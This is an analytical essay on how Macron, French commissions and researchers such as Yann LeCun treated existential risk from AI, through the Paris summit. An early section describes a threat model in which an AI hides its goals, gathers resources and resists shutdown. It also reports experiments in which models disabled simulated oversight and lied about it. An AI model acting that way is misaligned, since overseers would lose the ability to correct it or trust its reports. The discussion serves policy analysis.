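# French elite skepticism of existential risk from AI, from Macron's first AI strategy to the Paris summit

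## The extinction warnings and the people who shape French AI policy

From 2018 to 2025, President Emmanuel Macron, a government AI commission, and several of France's best-known researchers and company founders treated human extinction by AI as hypothetical, distant, or a distraction from more useful work. During part of that period, scientists and company heads in Britain and North America were asking governments to take the possibility seriously, and in 2023 the British government held an international summit focused on such dangers. France hosted a later summit in the series in Paris in February 2025 and shifted its focus towards innovation. In November 2026, France sponsored a declaration that names loss of control over AI as a risk.

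### The danger and its vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, as in a world where people survive but no longer decide anything important. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

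Loss of control and existential risk overlap but are not the same. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, and might leave humanity alive but wholly marginal. If that condition were permanent, it would still be existential in the sense used here. Conversely, a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen could endanger the species even if nobody had lost control of any machine.

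A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the frontier models of early 2023 are ordinary technology now. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses a stricter threshold of "all or almost all cognitive tasks" and calls such a system hypothetical. Someone who says AGI is far off may therefore doubt the technology or may only be using a stricter definition.

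The argument that advanced AI could escape human control starts with how models are made. Developers train a model on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it pursuing something other than what they meant. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. With a weak system, people notice the error and fix it. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and computer intrusion might pursue a mistaken goal more successfully by hiding the goal, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from switching the system off. Competition also gives companies and states a reason to connect such systems to banks, power grids and laboratories before anyone knows how to check them. The argument requires a system to have these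 abilities, a tendency to use them against human intentions and an opportunity to do so, but it does not require the system to be conscious or hostile.

Researchers have produced parts of this behaviour in laboratories. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models given a goal and told to achieve it "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. The report nevertheless judged, in February 2026, that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, because they could not combine the necessary abilities reliably over long periods. That judgement is likely to date quickly, since the report also estimates that the length of task an agent can carry out alone doubles about every seven months.

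Some experts find extinction plausible, while others think AI will never gain the abilities required or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but still recommended that institutions keep watching for their components. Doubt about extinction is therefore not unique to France, but France stands out for how many people close to power shared it and how they acted on it.

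### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public texts brought the warnings into politics in 2023. French documents have confused the two, although they have little in common beyond their general subject.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter, is dated 22 March 2023, and newspapers reported on it a week later. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write common safety rules, while other AI work could continue. The letter did not use the word "extinction", but it raised fears of propaganda, the automation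 of jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilization.

Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories, and the count later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, also signed. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute admitted that pranksters had added false names before it was ready to publish the letter, and that some genuine signatories did not agree with every line.

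The extinction statement came two months later, on 30 May 2023, from a different organization, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. In a single sentence of 22 words, the *Statement on AI Risk* says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and sets that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause, law or deadline. Bengio signed this text too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and the French researcher Yann LeCun. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, laboratories that the pause letter had asked to stop, also signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders had signed from Meta, which employed LeCun and ran a large research laboratory in Paris.

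A reader can think the risk of extinction deserves priority and still consider a six-month pause useless, or want a pause because of propaganda and lost jobs while finding the risk of extinction absurd. The objection that nobody could enforce a moratorium applies to the March letter but not to the one-sentence May statement.

### What Bletchley Park put on the agenda

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society at Bletchley Park. The organizers' briefing, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), focused narrowly on misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack that AI makes easier, and loss of control over advanced systems. A round table on the first day dealt only with loss of control. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the Washington think tank CSIS credited the summit with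 bringing long-term risks to the front of the safety debate and noted that this caused controversy.

Twenty-eight countries, including China, the United States and France, joined the European Union in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and of unintended problems of control. It never mentions extinction, and it also covers bias, privacy and the needs of poorer countries. Even so, the French government had endorsed a text that treats control of frontier AI as a matter for international cooperation.

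The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, but disagreed about which risks should come first, with some pointing to threats to democracy and equality. They agreed to support a scientific report led by Bengio, which became the series of international safety reports. Some governments and ten companies also backed state-led testing of new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists France among these governments and Mistral AI as the only company from the European Union.

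Bolder ideas went on a list for later meetings, including the idea that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. According to the chair's summary, participants were expected to take up these ideas at "forthcoming AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France. The French organizers later called theirs the AI Action Summit instead.

### Who decides and who is heard in France

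The president sets the direction of French AI policy. Macron launched the national AI strategy in 2018, and although Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne announced the AI Commission in September 2023, its members delivered their report to the president the following March, as CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »* recounts. One of the commission's two chairs was Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive who also chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading Paris university. Macron then made her special envoy to prepare the Paris summit, the government's main diplomatic event on AI.

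The digital ministry is less powerful than its name suggests. It is usually a junior post attached to the economy ministry, and at least four people held it between 2022 and 2025. Many other offices share responsibility for AI policy. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's national audit court, described the management of the strategy's first phase as a complicated interplay of many actors, put its eventual cost at 1.3 billion euros and found the tracking of that money incomplete. The government's own account, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), treats falling behind as the danger that calls for action. It presents AI as a race that France entered in 2017, first by supporting research, then by spreading AI through the economy and now through society.

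Parliament's office for scientific advice, OPECST, is made up of deputies and senators. It can investigate and question but cannot regulate. Its members are sometimes close to the policies they examine. In April 2018 Cédric Villani, a mathematician, deputy and first vice-president of the office, presented to it a report on AI that he had written for the prime minister. In November 2024 a deputy from the far-right National Rally and two senators, a conservative and a Socialist, signed the office's report on recent AI. Its summary, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), opens by describing a spectre that feeds both "irrational" anxieties and excessive expectations. Skepticism about AI fears evidently extended beyond the president's camp, and in this report it also applied to the industry's promises.

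Inria, the national institute for research in digital science, coordinated much of the strategy's research programme and provides the state with expertise. Among companies, policymakers listen most to Mistral AI. Arthur Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta's Paris laboratory. It quickly became the government's main evidence that Europe could build its own frontier models. Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an early adviser to the company. French researchers employed by American companies have also had influence in France, above all LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025.

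"Elite" here means holders of national office, heads of public research bodies, founders of prominent AI companies, and the scientists and intellectuals whom officials consult or invite to hearings. The word describes their access to decisions and implies nothing about merit or conspiracy.

The group was never unanimous. Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner at the national research centre CNRS and the university in Grenoble, signed the extinction statement. In January 2024 the Institut Montaigne, a think tank with close ties to large French companies, called for a national AI authority. Its paper, *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, describes evaluating models as a minimum safety net that would let the state step in when a risk became unacceptable. The institute treated the risks of the most advanced AI as a present task for government, though it did not predict extinction.

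### Four claims that go under one name

"Skepticism" about existential risk covers at least four different claims, and French speakers have made all of them.

The claim that AI cannot threaten humanity's existence covers every system that anyone will ever build. It needs an argument that there are permanent limits on machines or on their ability to overcome human defences, and one credible route to catastrophe would refute it.

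**Today's AI cannot do so.** The evidence for this claim comes from tests of existing models, so it has to be checked again with each new generation. Many people who worry about future AI accept the claim, including contributors to the international safety report.

A skeptic can accept that the danger may be real and still think it should not lead policy. Governments have limited money and attention, and the skeptic may prefer to use them to address jobs, discrimination, military uses or dependence on American suppliers. The usual reply, which the Future of Life Institute gave within days of its letter, is that working on present harms does not rule out working on future ones. That reply is weaker when both have to share a small staff or a two-day summit.

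**Those who warn of extinction do so from interest or ideology.** A milder, related claim came up in a May 2024 hearing of the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee. The political scientist Asma Mhalla urged deputies to stay calm and take apart the "narratives" about AI that come partly from Silicon Valley (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 55*, 2024). She was discussing geopolitics at the time and did not mention extinction.

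A person can hold any one of these views and reject the rest, except that anyone who thinks AI can never threaten humanity must also think that today's AI cannot. Someone can think today's AI poses no such threat and still accept that later AI could. A minister who puts jobs first because extinction is unlikely accepts that it is possible. Doubts about a speaker's motives don't show whether the danger is real. A company head may exaggerate a real danger to impress investors or to burden smaller rivals with rules, and a researcher whose employer sells AI has reasons to play it down. The same evidence can also weaken one view more than another. If a current model evaded its overseers outside the laboratory, that would count heavily against confidence in today's systems, but a government could still decide that unemployment was the more urgent problem.

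## Emmanuel Macron's statements on AI from 2018 to the eve of the summit

In his speeches and interviews on AI from March 2018 onwards, Macron warned of biased algorithms, abused medical records, lost jobs and machines that kill, and most often of Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology. No explicit denial that AI could endanger humanity's existence has been found in them, although a Fortune headline in June 2023 attributed something close to one to him. The case for calling him a skeptic therefore rests on which dangers he emphasized and which he left out.

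### The 2018 strategy and the Villani report

The first national AI strategy drew on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy (Villani, 2018). Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned it in September 2017 and gave him six months. Villani worked with a research director from Inria, an armaments engineer from the defence ministry and four staff members of the Conseil national du numérique, the state's advisory council on digital affairs. They also heard from entrepreneurs, journalists and science-fiction writers, and the report includes short stories by two of these writers.

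The recommendations were more practical. Villani wanted France to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence, and to open up the data used to train AI systems. In a ten-page summary, the Villani mission proposed letting the state sometimes force the release of data of general interest. It also wanted copyright reform to let researchers mine texts and data, so that French public research could compete in a field that American and Chinese companies dominated. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018) records that when Villani presented the report to parliament a week after its publication, the scientific office sat jointly with the National Assembly's economic affairs committee, so AI came before the deputies as an economic subject as much as a scientific one.

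Macron announced his first AI strategy on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France in Paris. In *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Cassard (2019) describes a day of debates about Villani's report, with LeCun among the speakers. Earlier that week, officials had told Reuters that the president was preparing an "offensive" on AI. According to Mediapart's *Macron wants France to win Artificial Intelligence 'arms race'*, he wanted to keep France and Europe from falling behind Google, Microsoft and Alibaba.

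The state would spend 1.5 billion euros over five years, and Campus France's *Artificial intelligence* (2018) reports a further 500 million in private money. Inria would coordinate a research programme across a network of four or five institutes. New chairs would attract foreign scientists, and the government aimed to double AI training. In this account of the speech, the risk Macron dwelt on was that France could run out of its excellent researchers, who cost less than their foreign counterparts. He spoke with urgency about an opportunity that France might miss, telling the audience, "This revolution won't happen in 50 or 60 years, it's happening right now," as quoted in The Connexion's *Macron pushes French AI potential*.

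The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research grouped the measures under talent, the spread of AI through the economy and society, and ethics. The plan included transparent algorithms and an "IPCC" for AI, an expert panel modeled on the one that assesses climate science for the United Nations. Such a panel could in principle have examined extreme risks, as the international reports led by Bengio later did.

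Two days after the speech, the American magazine WIRED published an interview with Macron by Nicholas Thompson, and Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) picked out the main exchanges. Macron thought AI could jeopardize democracy and "totally dismantle our national cohesion and the way we live together". Medical records, for example, could transform health care, or private companies could abuse them. He promised to guarantee that algorithms were not biased by gender or age, and warned that people would reject the technology if the state neglected this. In *French President* (2018), the American privacy group EPIC welcomed his promise to open the algorithms of the French government and of companies that received public funding.

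Macron expected AI to eliminate jobs in the very short run and create them in other sectors. He complained that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon paid too little tax in Europe, and thought Americans might one day find them "too big to be governed". He advised against blocking change that was coming anyway, and said people should try to be at the front of it to understand it and deal with it. Much of what he later said about AI builds on that advice.

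Two of his answers to Thompson touch on who controls a machine. He was "dead against" letting AI kill, because someone must always bear the responsibility. He also called it "pure imagination" that cars would operate without drivers, since people would have to make the critical choice at critical moments, as in aircraft. His position on weapons is a rule for governments and armies that can hold however the technology develops. His remark about cars was a forecast that proved wrong, as Waymo has carried paying passengers in Arizona without a driver since 2020. In both cases he assumed that people could keep the decision if they wanted to, which warnings about loss of control dispute. Axios' digest contains no question about extinction or about machines that resist correction, though it is too short to show much about the rest of the conversation.

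### VivaTech, two weeks after the extinction statement

By June 2023, the extinction statement had just been published, and a head of state would almost certainly have known about existential risk from AI. On 14 June, Macron appeared at VivaTech, the annual technology fair in Paris. The European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the same day.

Macron had prepared for the fair by meeting founders and researchers at the Élysée, the presidential palace. Bloomberg (2023) listed Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, Laurent Daudet of the AI company LightOn and Antoine Bordes of the defence company Helsing among the participants. At VivaTech, four entrepreneurs joined the president on stage, and each asked one question. Mensch, whose four-week-old company had just raised 105 million euros, asked how France and Europe planned to create European champions.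 He said they must not depend too much on partners for such an important technology, and added that the rules under discussion in the European Parliament could hamper innovation.

According to French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023), the president's answer lasted 16 minutes. Macron recalled the 2018 plan and judged France well placed in continental Europe and a little behind Britain. He said the Americans and the Chinese were moving much faster than either France or Europe. He announced 500 million euros, which AFP's *Macron demands French AI 'champions'* (2023) described as money to create French AI champions. The French government's official release two days later, *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent de la France* (2023), assigned the sum to five to ten research and training centres, which were to train large numbers of AI specialists by 2030.

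"We're too far behind in terms of innovation and we're regulating too slowly," Macron said, as reported in *France's Macron wants to boost AI* (Corbet, 2023). He encouraged the European Union to pass its rules soon, but feared that they would rest on nearly obsolete knowledge, and he was wary of making them too rigid. He said the worst scenario would be a Europe that invested much less than the Americans and the Chinese and yet began by regulating. He also wanted wider talks on regulation that would include Britain and the United States, perhaps through UNESCO or the OECD, which both have their headquarters in Paris.

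The point about obsolete knowledge is a good objection to a law full of technical detail. It applies equally to any assurance that AI is safe, though Macron did not draw that conclusion in the passages reporters quoted.

Vanham and Gordon (2023) covered the same appearance for Fortune in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*. The headline comes closer than anything else in this record to a denial of existential risk by Macron, but the article quotes him only as saying "We're going to invest like crazy", and his lack of worry is the journalists' inference. Vanham, who attended the fair, contrasted American company heads who were warning Washington that AI could "destroy humanity" with a French president who was urging start-ups to catch up. The journalists' claim that he was encouraging start-ups "rather than threatening to regulate" them also fits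 poorly with his complaint, at the same event, that Europe was regulating too slowly.

Macron had also arranged to meet Elon Musk, the most famous signatory of the pause letter, that week. They were to discuss rules for AI and social media, but Macron presented the meeting chiefly as a way of "promoting France and Europe's attractiveness". Musk had spoken a month earlier of significant investments by Tesla in France, and was thus coming to Paris mainly as a possible investor.

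### The remarks in Toulouse on the AI Act

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, Macron sent a video message to a start-up event in Paris. The European Union was trying to finish the AI Act before the end of the year. Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023) quotes him calling for "controlled, not punitive" regulation and a law that would "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves".

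A law about uses requires a company that sells software for sorting job applications to show that the software treats applicants fairly. The developer of the underlying model has no duties until someone uses the model for a purpose the law covers. Under a law about the technology, the developer has to test the model itself for dangerous abilities, whatever customers plan to do with it. Macron's preference for regulating uses has sensible grounds, since harm to people usually comes through a particular use, and testing duties weigh more on a company of twenty people than on Google. However, loss of control could begin in the developer's laboratory, during training or internal trials, before the model has any customers, and a law confined to uses would not cover it.

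The negotiators agreed on the Act in December, with duties for developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones for developers of the most capable models. Macron criticized the agreement within days, in a speech in Toulouse on 11 December. Brussels Signal (2023) quotes his warning that Europe could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". He said that Europeans were very far behind the Chinese and the Americans, and that the British would not face such restrictions. If the law made Europe lose leaders or pioneers, he said, the Union would have to revisit it. Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* (2023) also describes him as worried that European companies would fall further behind. French newspapers also took the remarks as a criticism of Thierry Breton, the French European commissioner who had championed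 the Act.

In the passages these outlets quote, the only dangers Macron mentions are to European industry. He argued about who would bear the cost of rules, and did not call the risks of advanced models imaginary. He had a point about cost, since a young European developer has fewer lawyers than its American rivals and less income to pay them with. His remark about things Europe no longer invents is weaker, because the Act binds foreign companies that sell in the European market. A continent that imports its AI can still set conditions for it, as Europe does for imported cars and medicines.

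### Sorbonne, Élysée and CNBC in spring 2024

Macron's long speech at the Sorbonne on 25 April 2024 was about Europe, and AI was one subject among many. In the French text, published as *Discorso di Emmanuel Macron nell'anfiteatro dell'Università Sorbona di Parigi* (2024), he returned to the themes of an address he had given there seven years before. He spoke of Europe as mortal and feared it could decline for lack of defence, industry and confidence in its own model. He saw AI as part of the remedy and counted it among five technologies in which Europe should lead the world by 2030.

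On 21 May Macron gathered AI researchers and company founders at the Élysée. The French government said it was supporting AI with about 2.5 billion euros through France 2030, a state investment programme. It counted 600 French AI start-ups, 24 percent more than in 2021, and called the country the leading AI ecosystem in Europe. Nine research and training centres shared 360 million euros. The French Ministry of Culture lists 75 million for the group around Université Paris Sciences et Lettres, and 70 million each for those at Grenoble and at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The ministry's English version of the announcement also credits France with Llama 2 and Llama 3, alongside Mistral Large. The Llama models belong to Meta, so officials who spoke of sovereignty also counted work done for an American employer.

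In the same week Macron gave a half-hour interview to Andrew Ross Sorkin of the American channel CNBC. Sorkin cited Mensch, who had called a workplace revolution the biggest risk of AI, and asked Macron for his view. Macron answered that AI would be a revolution for work "for good and bad". He said it would raise productivity and transform many jobs, and that the state would have to retrain a lot of people.

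He supported this with the history of industrial robots, recalling that in the 1990s many people feared robots would take factory jobs. High-wage countries that installed them kept their industry, while France held back and lost more of it. The comparison is a serious argument about employment, because a country that refuses a labour-saving machine still has to compete with countries that use it. But it is not evidence about the risk of extinction, since a welding robot repeats the movements that engineers give it, and nobody feared that it would hide its intentions or copy itself to another factory.

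Macron then came closer to discussing the fate of humanity than he does anywhere else in this record. He told Sorkin that the question was how to put AI at the service of humanity and not have it seen as a "substitute of humanity", which he called an "awful project". The phrase reads more naturally as a reference to replacing workers, since it came between remarks on robots and on the number of good jobs. Out of context, it could be taken as a rejection of the idea, popular with some technologists, that machines should succeed human beings. He went on to say that there were risks and that governments had to assess them, but he didn't say which risks.

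The rest of the conversation dealt with wealth, copyright and the power of big companies. Macron wanted global rules to protect artists and writers, and thought AI need not threaten them if governments regulated it properly. He suspected large American companies of buying smaller innovators to keep them from becoming rivals. CNBC's report of the interview, carried by NBC Los Angeles, leads with his view that it was "insane" for all the giants to come from China and the United States. Neither Sorkin nor Macron brought up extinction.

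On 9 February 2025, the eve of the Paris summit, Macron went on French television and announced private investments far larger than any of these public sums.

### What held and what shifted

Throughout these years Macron treated falling behind as the main danger. The rivals changed a little, from named companies in 2018 to countries in 2023, with Britain briefly among them, but he kept proposing the same remedy, which was to train people, attract researchers and help French companies grow. He linked falling behind to his other worries through sovereignty: if American firms held the medical records and the models, France could not protect its citizens' privacy or tax the profits, and it would have little say when others wrote the rules.

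His view of regulation changed more. In 2018 Macron presented transparency and protection against bias as conditions for public acceptance, which meant that rules helped innovation. By late 2023 he spoke of rules chiefly as a burden that could fall on the wrong companies. In 2024 he told CNBC that the right scale for regulation was global. Global rules fit the danger of extinction well, since a model that escaped human control in one country would not be confined there. Calling for them also suits a government that wants no binding law soon, because no world body can impose one on AI companies. UNESCO and the OECD, which he had suggested in 2023, both lack that power.

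Macron raised killing by machines and bias in the WIRED interview, but neither appears in the quoted remarks from VivaTech or Toulouse. Copyright is prominent by 2024. He still discussed job losses and expected new jobs to make up for them. The 2018 event was titled, in English, "AI for Humanity", and six years later he still asked that AI serve humanity. He used the word to describe what the technology was for, whereas the signatories of the extinction statement worried about whether humanity would survive it.

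### Denial, silence and priorities

Macron's silence on extinction in 2018 and 2024 is weak evidence of his views, because few heads of government faced questions about extinction by AI in 2018 and Sorkin steered the 2024 conversation to jobs. His silence at VivaTech is stronger evidence. The extinction statement was two weeks old, Macron spoke on AI for a quarter of an hour, and reporters from several news organizations were looking for a line to quote. If he had endorsed or mocked the warning, one of them would probably have reported it. Their accounts do not reproduce his whole answer, so this remains an inference, but indifference or caution explains the record better than a firm conviction either way.

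In these statements, Macron gave no argument that AI can never threaten humanity, and left the technical arguments to scientists like LeCun. He also did not say that existing systems posed no such threat. When he discussed those systems, he talked about their effects on work, privacy and art.

He also did not accuse those who warn of extinction of acting out of self-interest or ideology. His criticism of American technology companies was about their taxes, their size and their purchases of competitors. He treated Musk, whose warnings about AI were well known, as a guest.

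The record does support attributing to Macron the view that danger to humanity should not lead AI policy. He never said so explicitly, but it follows from where he put the state's money and what he criticized in the AI Act. The label "skeptic" still needs care, because his government endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, five weeks before his speech in Toulouse. He would have had little reason to sign if he thought such harm impossible, though governments also sign such texts for the sake of good relations.

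Macron's best defence is his 2018 advice that a country should be at the front of a change to deal with it. In June 2023 France had no frontier model and no power over the companies that did. On this view, building a French laboratory was a way to gain influence over how AI developed. Mistral AI backed state-led testing at Bletchley Park, which is some evidence for this view. But a new laboratory also adds to the competition that makes developers hurry, and Mensch used his one question to the president at VivaTech to ask for champions and lighter rules.

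## The technical arguments of Yann LeCun and other French researchers

Macron left the technical arguments to scientists, and LeCun has made them at length in lectures, interviews and debates. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun told the Google executive James Manyika that machines will undoubtedly match people in every domain one day. But he disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winners, about how soon that will happen and how hard it will be to keep such machines under control.

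LeCun argues that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, have no model of the physical world and cannot plan, so they will not reach human-level intelligence by growing larger. He thinks other designs will reach it, but that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He says engineers will make those designs safe by having each system pursue set objectives within guardrails, and that this will happen as the technology matures, as it did with the safety of jet engines.

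### What language models lack

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call such a model autoregressive because each output becomes part of its next input.

LeCun thinks text is a poor source of knowledge about the world. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compared a model's training data with what a small child sees. The model was trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and, at 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 50 times as much data. In an interview the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he added that people rarely write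 down what they learned as babies because everyone already knows it.

Bytes are a crude measure of knowledge. One moment of vision is much like the next, so most of the child's visual data is redundant, and people blind from birth have plenty of common sense. LeCun's reply to the point about blindness is that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of sight.

LeCun wants a world model, a component that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A system with a world model can plan by simulating sequences of actions and choosing one that reaches its goal. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The traveler has to get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street and, before that, getting up from a chair. He conceded to Fridman that a language model can handle the upper levels of this plan, because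 people have described such journeys many times, but the lowest levels involve movements, such as standing up, that nobody can explain in words.

LeCun did not get a good world model by training a system to predict video pixel by pixel, because too much of any scene is unpredictable. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the scene into an abstract description that omits the unpredictable detail and makes its predictions at that level. He compares this with the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature without tracking the position of each molecule.

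LeCun also objected that a language model uses the same computation on every token, whether the question is easy or impossible, while a person thinks longer about a hard one. But he noted that total computation grows with the length of the answer, so a model that writes pages of working before it answers uses more on a hard problem. Developers have since trained models to do this. Adam Brown, a physicist and Google researcher, defended the present design more broadly in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder reported. Brown compared learning to predict the next token with biological evolution, in which the simple rule of leaving more offspring produced complex creatures.

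### The error-accumulation argument

One of LeCun's arguments is mathematical. Let *e* be the probability that any single token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and can't be corrected later, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.0043% | practically zero |
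| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting a model's error rate to a tenth lets it write only about ten times as much with the same chance of failing. LeCun concluded at Harvard that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the fault.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption".

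Whether errors are independent matters a great deal. Suppose a model misreads one question in a hundred and gets every token of that answer wrong, but answers the other 99 perfectly. Its average error rate is 1 percent per token, as in the top row of the table, yet it succeeds 99 percent of the time, however long the answers are. Real models fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. Many tokens are almost determined by the ones before them, and mistakes cluster where several continuations are plausible.

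*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* describes how the model computes each new token afresh from the preceding text. Because that text includes any earlier mistakes, the model can also correct them, much as a person does when rereading a draft.

A model recovers from errors far more reliably when something outside it checks its work. At the 1 percent error rate, a block of 100 tokens is right 37 percent of the time. If a checker tests each block before the model goes on, the model needs an average of 2.7 attempts per block and writes about 2,700 tokens to complete a 1,000-token task. If the checker could only accept or reject the finished answer, the model would need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million tokens. With regular checks, the number of tokens written grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially. The calculation generously assumes that the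 checker never errs and that a correct block never leads into a dead end. Miranda suggests that, if real systems do recover in this way, the useful comparison is between language models with and without a checker, which would be a different research programme from abandoning them.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics has such a checker in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language.

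The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rest on three standard axioms.

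If each line counts as a single step and the error rate is 1 percent, LeCun's formula gives the chance of a flawless proof as one in a number with about 74,000 digits. For an even chance, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 25 million lines. Claude almost certainly did not write that accurately. Far more plausibly, it wrote a great many faulty lines and the checker caught them.

The proof refutes the argument as a forecast of what people can build with language models. It does not refute the algebra, or show that a model working alone is reliable over such a length. In slides from 2024, LeCun listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things these models were not good for.

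LeCun had offered a defence before the proof appeared. He told Manyika that a computer can run programs and check proofs, and that systems which generate many candidates and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs" but perform a primitive kind of search. That description is fair, but it means his verdict applies only to a way of using language models that developers have already abandoned. His verdict therefore gives little reason to expect the systems they do build to stay weak.

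### The physical world

His argument is stronger outside mathematics. No program can certify that a robot's grip on a wet plate will hold, and a robot that drops the plate cannot undo the mistake. Trial and error in a kitchen is slow and breaks things, whereas a model can submit thousands of faulty proofs to the proof checker Lean quickly and without damage.

LeCun made this point within days of the proof. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, saw the result as a sign that superintelligence was on its way. LeCun replied that an AI which still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence). Driverless taxis already carry passengers, so the remark is not literally true. It is stronger as a point about learning, because the companies behind those taxis needed years of data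 and specialized engineering, while a teenager, in LeCun's favourite comparison, needs 20 hours of practice.

Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October 2026. They reported that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds generally, making models larger is a poor way to give them physical understanding. That would support LeCun's choice of research, but it would also suggest a cheaper way to build the abilities he says are missing.

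How much this reduces the danger depends on how much physical work a dangerous system would have to do itself. A system that cannot clear a table would need people or existing machines to act for it, and people can refuse. But hacking, persuasion and designing a pathogen require little or no dexterity, and these abilities feature most in the warnings of 2023.

### The wish to dominate

LeCun repeated his argument about motives at the public Munk debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. He and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the campaign for the pause letter, spoke in favour.

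In interviews with Rudyard Griffiths of the Canadian outlet The Hub, LeCun said the urge to dominate comes from evolution. He argued that humans, baboons and chimpanzees have it because they are social species with hierarchies, while orangutans, which he considers almost as smart as humans, are not and have no desire to dominate. He added that the smartest humans generally aren't the ones who want to lead. He concluded that the drive to dominate is separate from intelligence and that engineers can simply leave it out of AI systems.

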